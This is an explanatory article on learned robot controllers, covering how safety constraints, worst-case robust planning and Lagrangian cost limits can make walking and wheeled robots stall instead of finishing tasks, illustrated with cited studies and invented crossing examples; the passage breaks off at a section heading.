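# Safety versus task completion in learned control: why cautious policies stall and how layered controllers respond

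## What do safety, recovery and task completion mean for a learned controller?

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that turns a machine's sensor readings into motor commands using rules learned in training rather than written by a programmer. Such controllers run walking robots, drones, cars and the wheeled robots that carry things around hospitals. Engineers want the machine to do its job without hurting anyone, falling over or breaking. These goals conflict because most accidents require motion. A controller under heavy pressure to avoid accidents can do so by hardly moving, which leaves the job undone. Roboticists who work on crowded spaces call one version of this the freezing robot problem.

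A walking robot has to cross a room to a door, and a low step runs across the floor in between. The robot's *state* is a list of numbers describing its situation at one moment, including its position, heading, joint angles and speeds, and the place and height of the step. An *action* is the next command to the motors. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the controller observes, usually a partial and noisy reading of the state, to an action, many times a second. The designer writes a *reward*, a number for each moment of a trial, such as a small amount for every centimetre gained towards the door and a large deduction for a fall. In *reinforcement learning*, a training program runs the policy over and over, mostly in simulation, and adjusts the policy's network so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. The aim is to increase the *return*, the sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2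 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for a little less.

*TASC* (Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains a wheeled service robot to cross a simulated room full of walking people. The policy receives 127 numbers, seven about the robot and its goal and eight for each of up to fifteen pedestrians. Sixty times a second, it outputs a forward speed and a turning rate. The reward increases with progress and decreases with closeness to people, and each trial ends with +50 for arrival or −50 for a collision or running out of time. The tested policy had about 150 days' worth of robot experience, gathered in about nine hours by running 10,000 simulations in parallel. The reward combines safety and progress in one sum, and considering them separately helps show what is lost by adding them.

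### Safety and liveness

The distinction comes from computer science. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) separates two kinds of property that programmers must prove: *safety* properties, which state that something will not happen, and *liveness* properties, which state that something must happen. For the walking robot, safety means that the state never enters a forbidden set, such as the states where its body touches the floor. Liveness means that it eventually gets to the door.

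*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the difference between safety and liveness precisely. A breach of safety happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing that follows can repair it. Liveness requires that something good eventually happens, so no unfinished run can violate it. A robot that has stood at the wall for an hour has not yet failed to reach the door. Engineers therefore add a deadline. For example, *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) requires a simulated rocket to reach its landing pad within one second. On the strict definition, a deadline turns the requirement into a safety property, because the breach now happens at an identifiable moment, but control engineers still call it liveness.

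If the walking robot just stands at the wall, it never falls, so it satisfies the safety requirement, but it never arrives. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, point out that it is trivial to design a controller that is only safe (it never moves) or only live (it heads for the goal at full speed, ignoring every obstacle). The hard part is designing one that is both safe and live.

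A robot cannot always stay safe by standing still, though. A drone has to keep its rotors turning, a legged robot cannot freeze halfway through a step, and people may walk into a robot that has stopped. Papers treat this last case differently, so robots described as "safe" can have rather different collision records. Under what Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety, a collision with a moving obstacle does not count against a robot that had stopped. Malmir and colleagues count every contact. In their most crowded test, with ten pedestrians, the robot was moving at less than 0.2 metres per second just before 38% of the collisions.

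Much of the theory of safe control rests on *forward invariance*. A set of states is forward invariant under a controller if every run that starts inside the set stays inside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, write the safe set as all states $x$ with $h(x) \ge 0$, where $h$ might be the robot's distance from the nearest wall, less a margin. They keep the state inside by choosing actions that satisfy

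$$\dot h(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The robot may approach a wall quickly from far away and has to slow down as the margin shrinks. If the robot stands still, $\dot h$ is zero. Inside the safe set the right-hand side is never above zero, so the condition holds at every moment, for ever. The formula has no term for the door.

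Proofs about real designs have the same gap. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), the safety theorem is that the vehicle keeps to its speed limits whenever it is inside the goal region. A vehicle that never reaches the region also satisfies this theorem. A second theorem, on liveness, establishes that suitable accelerations can still bring the vehicle to its waypoint, but it holds only while the vehicle is moving forward and has not passed the waypoint. Mitsch and colleagues explain why liveness is usually harder to prove than safety. An obstacle that can move without restriction could block each new path the robot finds, so a proof of arrival must first limit how much the surroundings can obstruct the robot. The proof must also define progress, since a detour can lead away from the goal for a while.

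### Disturbance, recovery and reach-avoid

A robot can be clear of every obstacle and still be unable to avoid a collision. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) explains that the robot may be moving too fast, facing the wrong way, or too close to a moving object. The forbidden set therefore has a border zone of states that look safe but lead to a violation whatever the controller does.

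To picture the zone, suppose the walking robot moves at a fixed speed and only its forward lean varies (the numbers here are invented). From 0 to 12 degrees, the robot's emergency routine can plant a foot and bring the body upright. From 12 to 18 degrees, only a better routine could do so. From 18 to 70 degrees, no routine can prevent the fall, although the body has not touched anything yet. Beyond 70 degrees, the robot is on the floor, in the forbidden set.

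The emergency routine is a *recovery policy*, and the states in the first stretch are *recoverable*. The *task policy* does the assigned job, which here is walking to the door. Recoverability is defined relative to a particular recovery policy, so a state can be unrecoverable under that policy even if other actions could still save the robot.

The borders on the strip also depend on *disturbances*, which are influences the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind, a shove, another driver's decision, or an error in the controller's own model of the machine. If somebody may push the robot while it recovers, the first stretch might end at 8 degrees instead of 12. Derajić models this as a game between controller and disturbance, in which the disturbance can react to each action but cannot foresee the next. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so a guarantee proved under it also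 holds against any less well-informed disturbance. However, it also shrinks the region in which the robot may move.

Recovery can end somewhere other than the task's goal. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, call a state recoverable if switching to the recovery policy provably brings the robot safely back to a reference motion. That reference belongs to the recovery policy, and the task policy may be heading elsewhere. A walking robot could repeatedly stumble at the step and successfully recover to a steady stance on the near side without getting past it.

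To ask for safety and arrival together, researchers state a *reach-avoid* requirement: reach a goal set without first entering the forbidden set. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, define the reach-avoid set as all starting states from which some sequence of actions achieves this. In symbols, with goal set $\mathcal T$, forbidden set $\mathcal F$ and $s_t$ the state at time $t$, there must be a time $\tau \ge 0$ such that

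$$s_\tau \in \mathcal T \quad\text{and}\quad s_\kappa \notin \mathcal F \ \text{ for every } \kappa \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } \tau.$$

The set of states from which a robot can reach its goal safely can differ from the overlap between the states where it can stay safe and the states from which it can reach the goal. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons. First, the overlap includes some states that allow either outcome but not both. Faced with a step that is too high, the robot can wait safely on the near side, or it can tumble over and slide to the door. Second, the overlap leaves out some states that belong in the set. A robot sliding towards a drop cannot stay safe for ever, but if the goal mark lies before the edge, the robot will cross the mark before it falls, which meets the requirement. The requirement doesn't cover what happens after arrival unless the designer adds it.

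### How a trial ends

A controller is tested over many trials, and three outcomes matter here. The robot reaches the goal in time without entering the forbidden set (*success*), enters the forbidden set (*violation*), or stays safe but makes no lasting progress (*stall*). Logs usually record a stall as a timeout, which Malmir and colleagues call "the standard proxy for freezing".

The timeout count is an imperfect proxy because a timeout may come from a robot that never moved, one that paced back and forth, or one that needed five more seconds. The count also depends on the time limit. Malmir and colleagues allow 20 seconds, while the crowd-navigation study *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) allows 50, so their timeout rates cannot be compared directly. *ScanDreamer* (2026), a study of drone navigation, separately records a timeout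 that ends within two metres of the goal as a "near-goal stall".

A stall also doesn't prove that the controller was being careful. Malmir and colleagues retrained their policy eight times, and six of the resulting policies stood still in an empty room but navigated normally when one pedestrian was present.

Violation counts alone don't show most of this. The table compares four invented controllers in the room with the step, over 100 trials each. The last column gives the average final reward if arrival earns +50 and either failure earns −50.

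| Controller | Arrives | Falls | Stalls | Average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93 | 2 | 5 | 43 |
| B | 8 | 2 | 90 | −42 |
| C | 80 | 2 | 18 | 30 |
| D | 80 | 18 | 2 | 30 |

A and B have the same violation rate, so a safety report would rank them equally, even though B almost never crosses the room. C and D have the same average reward, but D falls nine times as often. Changing the reward weights does not fix this. If an arrival scored 1, a fall −10 and a stall 0, a controller with 90 arrivals, nine falls and one stall would average zero, as would a robot that never took a step.

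Published scores have the same weakness. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026), a paper on training navigation robots, includes a navigation score that gives −1 to every failure and $1 - 2T_s/T_{\max}$ to a success, where $T_s$ is the number of steps the robot used and $T_{\max}$ is the limit. A collision therefore scores the same as a timeout, and so does a success on the last allowed step. The paper also reports the success rate, which distinguishes that late success from a failure. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) never counts a trial that misses the goal as collision-free, even if the robot hits nothing, so an idle robot earns no credit for safety. That measure alone cannot distinguish an idle robot from one that hits obstacles, but the benchmark separately counts the steps the robot spends in contact with the obstacle.

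### Warranted and excess caution

Stalling is sometimes correct. If the step is higher than the robot can climb and there is no way round, the starting state lies outside the reach-avoid set, and waiting in front of the step is the best any controller can do. Slowing down before a step that the robot can climb may also be right, if it prevents falls. This kind of caution is *warranted*, because removing it would increase violations. Caution is *excess* when the robot could drop it and arrive more often with no more violations. In cases between these two, less caution brings both more arrivals and more violations, and whether to reduce it depends on how bad the violations are.

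Telling them apart requires a comparison with a less cautious version of the same controller. *OASIS* (Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani et al., 2026) reports one in simulation, with 500 trials per controller. Two of its designs for a wheeled robot differ only in whether the controller must obey constraints on how it approaches an obstacle. These constraints are of the same family as the condition on $\dot h$ above. Without them, 30.8% of trials ended in a collision or outside the permitted area, and 0.4% timed out. With them, the figures were 19.2% and 3.4%, and success rose from 68.8% to 77.4%. The constrained version had 58 fewer violations and 15 more timeouts, so the added caution seems worthwhile. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit, because the constrained version was chosen as the best of three training runs and the paper describes no such choice for the other.

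Malmir and colleagues tested a cruder kind of caution. They left their trained policy as it was and added a rule that sets the forward speed to zero whenever the estimated time to a collision drops below a threshold. With ten pedestrians in the room, 10,000 trials per row gave these percentages (most of the remaining trials ended at a wall):

| Stop when a collision is nearer than | Arrived | Hit a pedestrian | Timed out |
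|---|---|---|---|
| no rule | 78.8 | 17.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 s | 79.8 | 16.4 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 s | 76.0 | 19.8 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 s | 68.0 | 25.2 | 4.1 |
| 2.0 s | 52.9 | 30.9 | 14.0 |

The mildest rule helps slightly. The one-point improvement is close to the measurement error, but collisions also fell with five and with seven pedestrians. At one second or more, the rule reduces arrivals and increases collisions, so it is excess caution by the test above.

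The reason is that the simulated people steer around the robot only when it is near and in front of them, and they never slow down for it, so a robot that stops in their way gets hit. Malmir and colleagues think a temporary stop is the safer failure among real people. If so, the same two-second rule might be warranted in a hospital corridor.

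## Why does planning for the worst case favour doing nothing?

Malmir and colleagues stopped their robot with a hand-written rule. A planner can also stall without such a rule, because its designer asked for the policy that does best under the worst conditions. The standard mathematical model for this problem is the *robust Markov decision process*.

An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rewards and *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each possible next state after each action. Let $P$ stand for the full list of these probabilities and $R(\pi, P)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ when $P$ is true. If the designer knows $P$, finding the best policy is a routine calculation. Usually the designer only has an estimate from a limited number of trials, called the *nominal* model. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the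 usual remedy, which is to collect every plausible model into an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal P$. The set might contain all models whose probabilities lie within some $\epsilon$ of the estimate, with a larger $\epsilon$ for transitions that appear only a few times in the data. The robust problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal P}\ R(\pi, P).$$

Researchers read this max-min objective as a game in which the designer picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the model in the set that gives that policy its lowest return. If a set built from data has a 95% chance of containing the true model, then there is at least a 95% chance that the policy's true expected return is no lower than its worst-case value. This guarantee also covers a policy that never moves, whose value may be zero.

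### A robot that can cross or wait

Put the walking robot back in front of the step and give it two choices (all the numbers for this robot are invented). Reaching the door earns 10, a fall costs 50, and waiting earns 0. If the probability of a fall is $p$, crossing is worth

$$10(1-p) - 50p = 10 - 60p.$$

The engineers' best estimate of $p$ is 0.1, which makes crossing worth 4, so an ordinary planner crosses. But they have watched only a few crossings, so they include values up to 0.3 in the uncertainty set, and at 0.3 crossing is worth −8. Waiting is worth 0 under every model in the set, so the robust policy waits, and keeps waiting as long as the set stays the same. Its decision depends only on the top of the range, so the estimate of 0.1 has no effect.

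The decision switches at $p = 1/6$, so raising the top of the range from 0.15 to 0.18 would turn a robot that always crosses into one that never does. A penalty of 10 for never arriving moves the switch to 1/3. The robot then crosses even when the range reaches 0.3, because the worst-case value of crossing is −8 and the value of staying is −10. The penalty ends the stall by making the robot accept up to a one-in-three chance of falling, without making the crossing any safer.

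The example also assumes that waiting is perfectly safe. If the probability that a passer-by knocks over the waiting robot could be as high as 0.2, waiting is worth −10 in the worst case and the robust policy crosses. So worst-case planning favours inaction only where the designer is more certain about the results of waiting than of moving. That may not be true in a crowd, where people may also walk into a stopped robot.

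*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that shows the same preference more generally. For some common uncertainty sets, the worst-case value of an action equals its nominal value minus a penalty of $\gamma\beta\kappa$, where $\gamma$ is the discount, $\beta$ is the largest total change in the action's transition probabilities that the set permits, and $\kappa$ is half the gap between the values of the best and worst states. In the crossing example, the best state has a value of 10 and the worst −50, so $\kappa$ is 30. Moving 0.2 of probability from the door to the floor is a total change of 0.4, so with no discounting the penalty is 12 and the nominal value of 4 falls to −8, as before. The penalty grows with the designer's uncertainty about the action and with how bad the worst state in the problem is, even if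 the action cannot lead to that state. Kumar and colleagues concede that these sets may contain "absurd models" and make policies needlessly conservative, since the simplified calculation lets a probability drop below zero.

Wind does not depend on a drone's control policy, yet worst-case planning evaluates each policy under the wind that would harm it most. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) starts from this objection and proposes a tie-break. Among the policies with the best worst-case return, it selects one that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. If the crossing robot's range ended at exactly 1/6, crossing and waiting would tie at zero in the worst case, and the best-effort policy would cross because crossing is better at every lower probability.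 With a range that ends at 0.3, waiting has the better worst-case return, so the best-effort policy waits too.

### Bad luck at every step

Most tasks take many steps, and planners solve them backwards from the end with a robust version of the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\ \min_{P_{sa} \in \mathcal P_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'} P_{sa}(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

The value of a state $s$ is the value of its best action $a$, after the adversary has chosen the worst probabilities $P_{sa}$ for that action. The bracket adds the reward for the step to the discounted value of the next state $s'$. This recursion needs an assumption called *rectangularity*. The adversary chooses separately for every pair of state and action if the set is (s,a)-rectangular, or separately for every state if it is s-rectangular, in which case it may link the actions available there. Grand-Clément shows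 that without some such structure, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems.

Rectangularity can cause a stall by itself. Split the crossing into two legs, the approach and the step, and suppose that the probability of a fall on each leg lies somewhere between 0.01 and 0.15. If the adversary chooses separately for each leg, the recursion (again without discounting) goes like this:

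- From the halfway point, the last leg is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 50 = 1. That beats stopping, so a robot placed there would finish.
- From the start, the first leg leads to the halfway point, now worth 1, so it is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 50 = −6.65. The robot never sets out.

Now suppose the engineers know that the floor has a single wet patch but not which leg it is on. If one leg has a fall probability of 0.15, the other has 0.01. The chance of getting across is 0.85 × 0.99, or 84.15%, and crossing is worth 0.49 whichever leg is wet, so the robust policy crosses. Each leg's fall probability has the same range as before, but the two legs can no longer both be bad. A rectangular set has to include that case because it contains every combination of the legs' individual fall probabilities.

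The gap widens with distance. On a walk of ten legs, each with a fall probability of 0.01 normally and 0.05 at worst, walking all the way is worth 2.07 if only one leg can be bad and −14.08 if all of them can. In the second case, which is the rectangular version, the robot would walk to the door only if it were at most three legs away.

The wet-patch set is a small case of the "lightning does not strike twice" model, introduced by Mannor, Mebel and Xu, which gives the adversary a budget of $k$ departures from the nominal model. In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) call the worst case striking every state at once "a pessimistic scenario that rarely happens in practice", but they also prove that the budget makes planning much harder. With a budget of only two departures, it is NP-hard to decide whether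 any deterministic policy has a worst-case reward above zero, which for a robot that gets no reward by waiting means deciding whether to set out at all.

An adaptive version of the budget model is easy to solve, but it assumes the robot learns after each step whether the adversary has used some of its budget. Grand-Clément points out that a decision maker normally sees only the next state, not the probabilities that produced it. If the robot doesn't slip on the wet patch, it may not know that it has already crossed it.

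Rectangular sets can also remove the reason to investigate. In an example from Grand-Clément, one action leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, and the set contains only two models, which swap the actions' effects. A policy that remembers the result of its first action can choose correctly from then on, and it beats every policy that ignores the past. If the set also contains all mixtures of the two models, the adversary can pick the even mixture, under which each action is equally likely to lead to either state and memory doesn't help. For rectangular sets that include such mixtures, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, so a robot cannot improve its worst-case return by testing the floor with one foot. Some methods shrink the set with data gathered during operation, but a robot that only waits collects no data about the crossing.

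### Does linking the states help?

Bad conditions at different states often have a common cause. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, model this with *r-rectangular* sets. Each transition is a fixed mixture of $r$ underlying factors, and the adversary chooses the factors separately, so one bad factor affects many states together. The paper compares these sets with s-rectangular sets on two small problems. The first, with ten states, is maintaining a machine that wears out and can be repaired. The second is choosing a drug dose for a patient, with five states of health and a sixth for death.

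The table gives their results for the largest uncertainty they tried, where a single probability (or, in the factor-based set, an entry of a factor) may be off by up to 0.09. Rewards are scaled so that the ordinary policy gets 100 under the nominal model. The table shows each robust policy's worst case only for the set it was designed for.

| Problem | Policy | Nominal reward | Worst case, factor-based set | Worst case, s-rectangular set |
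|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | ordinary | 100.00 | 90.04 | 85.46 |
| Machine | robust, factor-based | 100.00 | 90.04 | – |
| Machine | robust, s-rectangular | 97.81 | – | 86.62 |
| Drug dose | ordinary | 100.00 | 35.63 | 31.51 |
| Drug dose | robust, factor-based | 92.92 | 36.56 | – |
| Drug dose | robust, s-rectangular | 89.56 | – | 38.69 |

On the machine problem, the factor-based method returned the ordinary policy unchanged, while the s-rectangular policy lost 2.19 points of nominal reward and gained 1.16 in the worst case. On the drug problem, the s-rectangular policy lost 10.44 points and gained 7.18 in the worst case. The factor-based policy lost less, 7.08 points, but gained only 0.93 in the worst case, which seems too little to justify the loss.

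Goyal and Grand-Clement also tested the policies on 10,000 random models, with every probability within 0.09 of its nominal value. The factor-based policy averaged 73.77 on the drug problem and the s-rectangular one 64.94. On the machine problem, the averages were 97.55 and 95.79. The more pessimistic s-rectangular set therefore lowered reward under typical errors as well as under the nominal model, although neither problem came close to producing a complete stall.

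The milder results must come from how large a change each set permits at individual states, because a later theorem rules out the links between states as the cause. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that when rewards do not depend on the next state, an r-rectangular set gives the same worst-case value as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Rewards in the machine and drug problems depend only on the current state and action, so the theorem applies to both.

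A common cause may not help, as the two-leg crossing shows. If one coat of polish makes both legs slippery, the worst case has both at 0.15, and crossing is again worth −6.65. The wet patch helped because it limited how many legs could be bad.

### Adversarial training

A walking robot has too many states for a table of values, so engineers approximate the max-min problem by training two networks against each other. One is the robot's policy. The other is an adversary that pushes the robot, alters its motor commands or corrupts its sensor readings, within fixed bounds that serve as the uncertainty set. The adversary receives a higher reward the worse the robot does. Training improves each network against the current version of the other.

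Kumar and colleagues distinguish training against an adversary from solving a robust Markov decision process, because such training aims at robustness in practice and may not find the max-min policy. The policy learns to withstand only the attacks its adversary discovers. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) shows this problem in a simulated four-legged robot. An adversary learned to topple the robot by pushing its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, and the researchers then retrained the walking policy to resist. A new adversary found a remaining weakness by pushing sideways in a direction the earlier attacks had not used. For this reason, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) ends its evaluation by freezing the finished policy and training a new adversary against it.

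If worst-case training encourages inaction, it should lower performance when no adversary is present. Recent experiments show this drop less often than the crossing example would suggest. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to showing it. Policies trained against attacks of one constant strength did well at that strength, but their robustness carried over poorly to much weaker or stronger attacks. A method that adapts the attacks to preserve part of the reward gave higher returns under attack and better performance without one. This suggests that a policy learns less from an adversary that is too strong for the task than from one that leaves some reward within reach.

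Other results show no loss. In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the *AD-RRL* method matched or beat its competitors in the undisturbed version of five simulated control tasks, over five runs each. In *Keep on Going* (2025), random changes to the test conditions significantly reduced the success of humanoid policies trained without an adversary but did not affect those trained with one. In *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a benchmark for robust learning, training the simulated runner HalfCheetah with disturbances may even have raised its reward in undisturbed tests.

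These findings don't refute the argument about waiting, because most of the simulated tasks don't offer the same choice. HalfCheetah mainly rewards forward speed. It gives no reward for standing still and no separate penalty for a tumble, so the policy has little to gain by stopping. The crossing robot stalls because the penalty for a fall is five times the reward for arriving, and waiting has no penalty. A test of whether adversarial training causes stalls would need rewards like the crossing robot's and a separate count of stalls.

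### Worst-case reward or worst-case constraint

The max-min objective uses the worst case for everything that affects the reward, including things unrelated to safety. Suppose a thick carpet might make the robot use so much energy that arriving would be worth −2 instead of 10, while the probability of a fall stays at 0.02. In the worst case, crossing is worth 0.98 × (−2) − 0.02 × 50 = −2.96, so the robust policy waits solely because of the possible energy use.

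A designer can separate the two concerns by keeping the nominal model $P_0$ for the reward and applying the worst case only to a safety constraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\ R(\pi, P_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P \in \mathcal P}\ C(\pi, P) \le d,$$

where $C$ is the probability of a fall (or another measure of harm) and $d$ is the limit. With a limit of 0.05, the robot on the carpet now crosses, since its fall probability never exceeds 0.02 and the crossing is nominally worth 8.8. HWC-Loco, a controller for humanoid walking, uses a constrained form of this kind.

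The constrained form can be bolder or more cautious than the max-min form, depending on the limit $d$. With the original rewards, the max-min robot crosses only if the worst-case probability of a fall is below 1/6. If the uncertainty set includes probabilities up to 0.3 and the designer sets $d$ at 0.35, the constrained robot crosses while the max-min robot waits, but only because the designer has accepted more risk. If the set goes up to 0.15 and $d$ is 0.1, the max-min robot crosses for a worst-case value of 1, while the constrained robot has to stay.

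Standing still is the only feasible policy when every way of reaching the door exceeds the limit under some model in the set and the limit rules out even occasional attempts. Raising the reward for arrival then has no effect, because the reward is not part of the constraint. The engineers can only gather data to shrink the set, build a robot that walks better, or raise the limit. If the limit applies to the average over trials, a robot with a worst-case fall probability of 0.3 per crossing could meet a limit of 0.2 by crossing in a random two-thirds of trials, although each crossing would still carry the full risk. If somebody may also knock over a waiting robot, there may be no feasible policy.

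Much of the theory takes the worst case of both the reward and the constraints. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) sets out the robust return and the constrained objective side by side. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) maximise the worst-case reward subject to worst-case constraints. A robot trained this way can stall because the carpet might make arriving unattractive, or because a waxed floor might make crossing too dangerous.

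In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly (2025) observes that the worst model for the reward may differ from the worst model for the constraint. In the robot's case, carpet is worst for the reward and wax is worst for the constraint. The standard recursion therefore fails when the reward and constraint are combined into a single sum. The paper's method reduces constraint violations first and turns to the worst-case reward once all the constraints hold, which prevents the policy from accepting falls in exchange for progress. But a robot that already satisfies every constraint by waiting will still wait if the carpet makes the worst-case value of crossing negative.

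### When a failure cannot be undone

The case for worst-case planning is strongest when failure is permanent. A robot that falls with probability $p$ on each crossing, and breaks for good at its first fall, completes $(1-p)/p$ crossings on average. That is 99 crossings if $p$ is 0.01 but only 19 if $p$ is 0.05, so underestimating $p$ by four percentage points can leave the robot with about a fifth as many crossings as expected. A robot that waits can still cross tomorrow if somebody dries the floor.

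The experiments of Goyal and Grand-Clement fit this pattern. With the same bound of 0.09 on each error, the ordinary policy's worst case in the s-rectangular set fell from 100 to 85.46 for the machine, which can be repaired, and to 31.51 for the patient, who cannot return from death. Not all of the difference comes from irreversibility, because the drug problem also weights the distant future more heavily, with a discount factor of 0.95 per step against 0.8 for the machine. Still, an ordinary policy is hard to defend for a patient when modest estimation errors can remove more than two-thirds of its value, and giving up 10 points of nominal reward may be reasonable in that case.

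Ordinary testing can miss worst-case failures. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* put a walking controller for a simulated four-legged robot through four kinds of stress test, and none caused a failure in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary made the same controller fail every time. Engineers can use an adversary this way to look for dangerous weaknesses without training the policy to optimise for the worst case.

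Changing what the policy practises is another way to reduce rare failures without making inaction more attractive. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) trains a network to predict future safety costs and uses the predictions to choose which terrain and disturbances the robot meets more often in training. The task reward stays the same. On the four-legged robot ANYmal-D, this reduced the rate of lower-leg collisions by 63% compared with a curriculum based on learning progress, and the rate fell in all three matched training runs. The robot can survive these collisions, so its trainers can measure how often they happen and reduce the rate. For a fall that would destroy the robot, they would also want a bound that holds under conditions not included in training, which a better curriculum does not provide.

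## How can penalties and cost limits teach a policy to avoid its goal?

Training can also limit harm without assuming an adversary. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, a separate *cost* counts safety violations, for example one point for every control step in which the walking robot's shin scrapes the step on the floor, and a limit applies to its expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

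Here $J_R$ and $J_C$ are the expected total reward and total cost over a trial under the training conditions, and $d$ is the *cost limit*.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed cost limits as the standard form for research on safe learning and built a set of simulated tasks, Safety Gym, for it. They objected to the older practice of subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward because a designer cannot tell in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the policy is unsafe, and if it is too severe, the policy "may fail to learn anything". With a limit, the designer sets the desired level directly. But the most common way of training a policy to meet a limit also uses a penalty, which can become too severe.

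### A price that rises too early

The *Lagrangian* method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by putting a price $\lambda$, called the multiplier, on each unit of cost. The policy trains to maximise $J_R - \lambda(J_C - d)$, and after each batch of trials the program adjusts the price. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe learning, gives the rule as

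$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it.

Suppose the walking robot earns 50 for reaching the door and nothing for anything else. When it is still clumsy, an attempt at the step costs 100 on average and succeeds once in 100 tries. With the penalty, an attempt is worth $0.5 - 100\lambda$, and staying on the near side is worth zero. These numbers are invented, but the limit of 25, the starting multiplier of 0.001 and the step size of 0.035 come from the example settings in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to another library. Three updates might go like this:

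| Update | Trials with an attempt | Average cost | New multiplier | Value of a clumsy attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80 | 1.926 | −192.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | 2.801 | −279.6 |
| 3 | 30% | 30 | 2.976 | −297.1 |

Before the first update, an attempt was worth 0.4, so the policy had a slight reason to try, but afterwards it has a strong reason not to. If each batch contains 30 trials, as it did for the simpler robots in Safety Gym, the robot makes 48 attempts in these three batches, and there is a 62% chance that none reaches the door. In that case, the policy has learned the penalty for the step but has never experienced what comes after it.

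If the robot now attempts the step in only 2% of trials, the average cost drops to 2, and four more updates bring the multiplier back to zero. Attempts are no longer penalized, but the robot reaches the door only about once in 5,000 trials, or once in 167 batches, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. If the policy drifts back towards frequent clumsy attempts, the average cost passes 25 and the multiplier rises again.

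Throughout training, there is a better policy than staying put. A practised robot that scrapes the step for only 10 control steps and arrives nine times in ten is well within the limit, and it would still score about 15 per attempt at the highest multiplier. But a half-trained robot that scrapes for 50 control steps and arrives half the time would lose about 124 per attempt at that multiplier. Staying put is therefore a *local optimum*, because the small changes that training makes would worsen the result even though a large change of behaviour would improve it.

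The clumsy robot could have met the limit without giving up, by attempting the step in a quarter of its trials. A multiplier of 0.005 is enough to make an attempt worth nothing, and the rule overshot that value by a factor of about 600. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains such overshoot in control-engineering terms. The rule adds up past violations, so the multiplier keeps rising while the cost is already falling, as in the second and third updates above. The paper adds terms that respond to the current excess over the limit and to its rate of change, which damps the swings.

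Real multipliers often change more slowly than in this example. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the multiplier with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The multiplier changed by an average of only 0.0075 per update. This slow adjustment caused the opposite problem, and the cost exceeded the limit in 38.7% of updates. According to the OmniSafe guide, a large starting multiplier or step size may lead to low reward, and a small one may lead to violations.

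An early sign of the problem came from Safety Gym's four-legged robot, Doggo. PPO learned to walk and collect high rewards without a cost limit, but failed to learn the tasks with one. With the multiplier, its average return over the six Doggo tasks was 0.0, on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1, while its cost stayed close to the limit. Ray and colleagues ran each task three times and did not tune the methods for best performance. The result does not prove that Doggo stood still, since aimless movement could also produce a zero return.

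### Better estimates of danger

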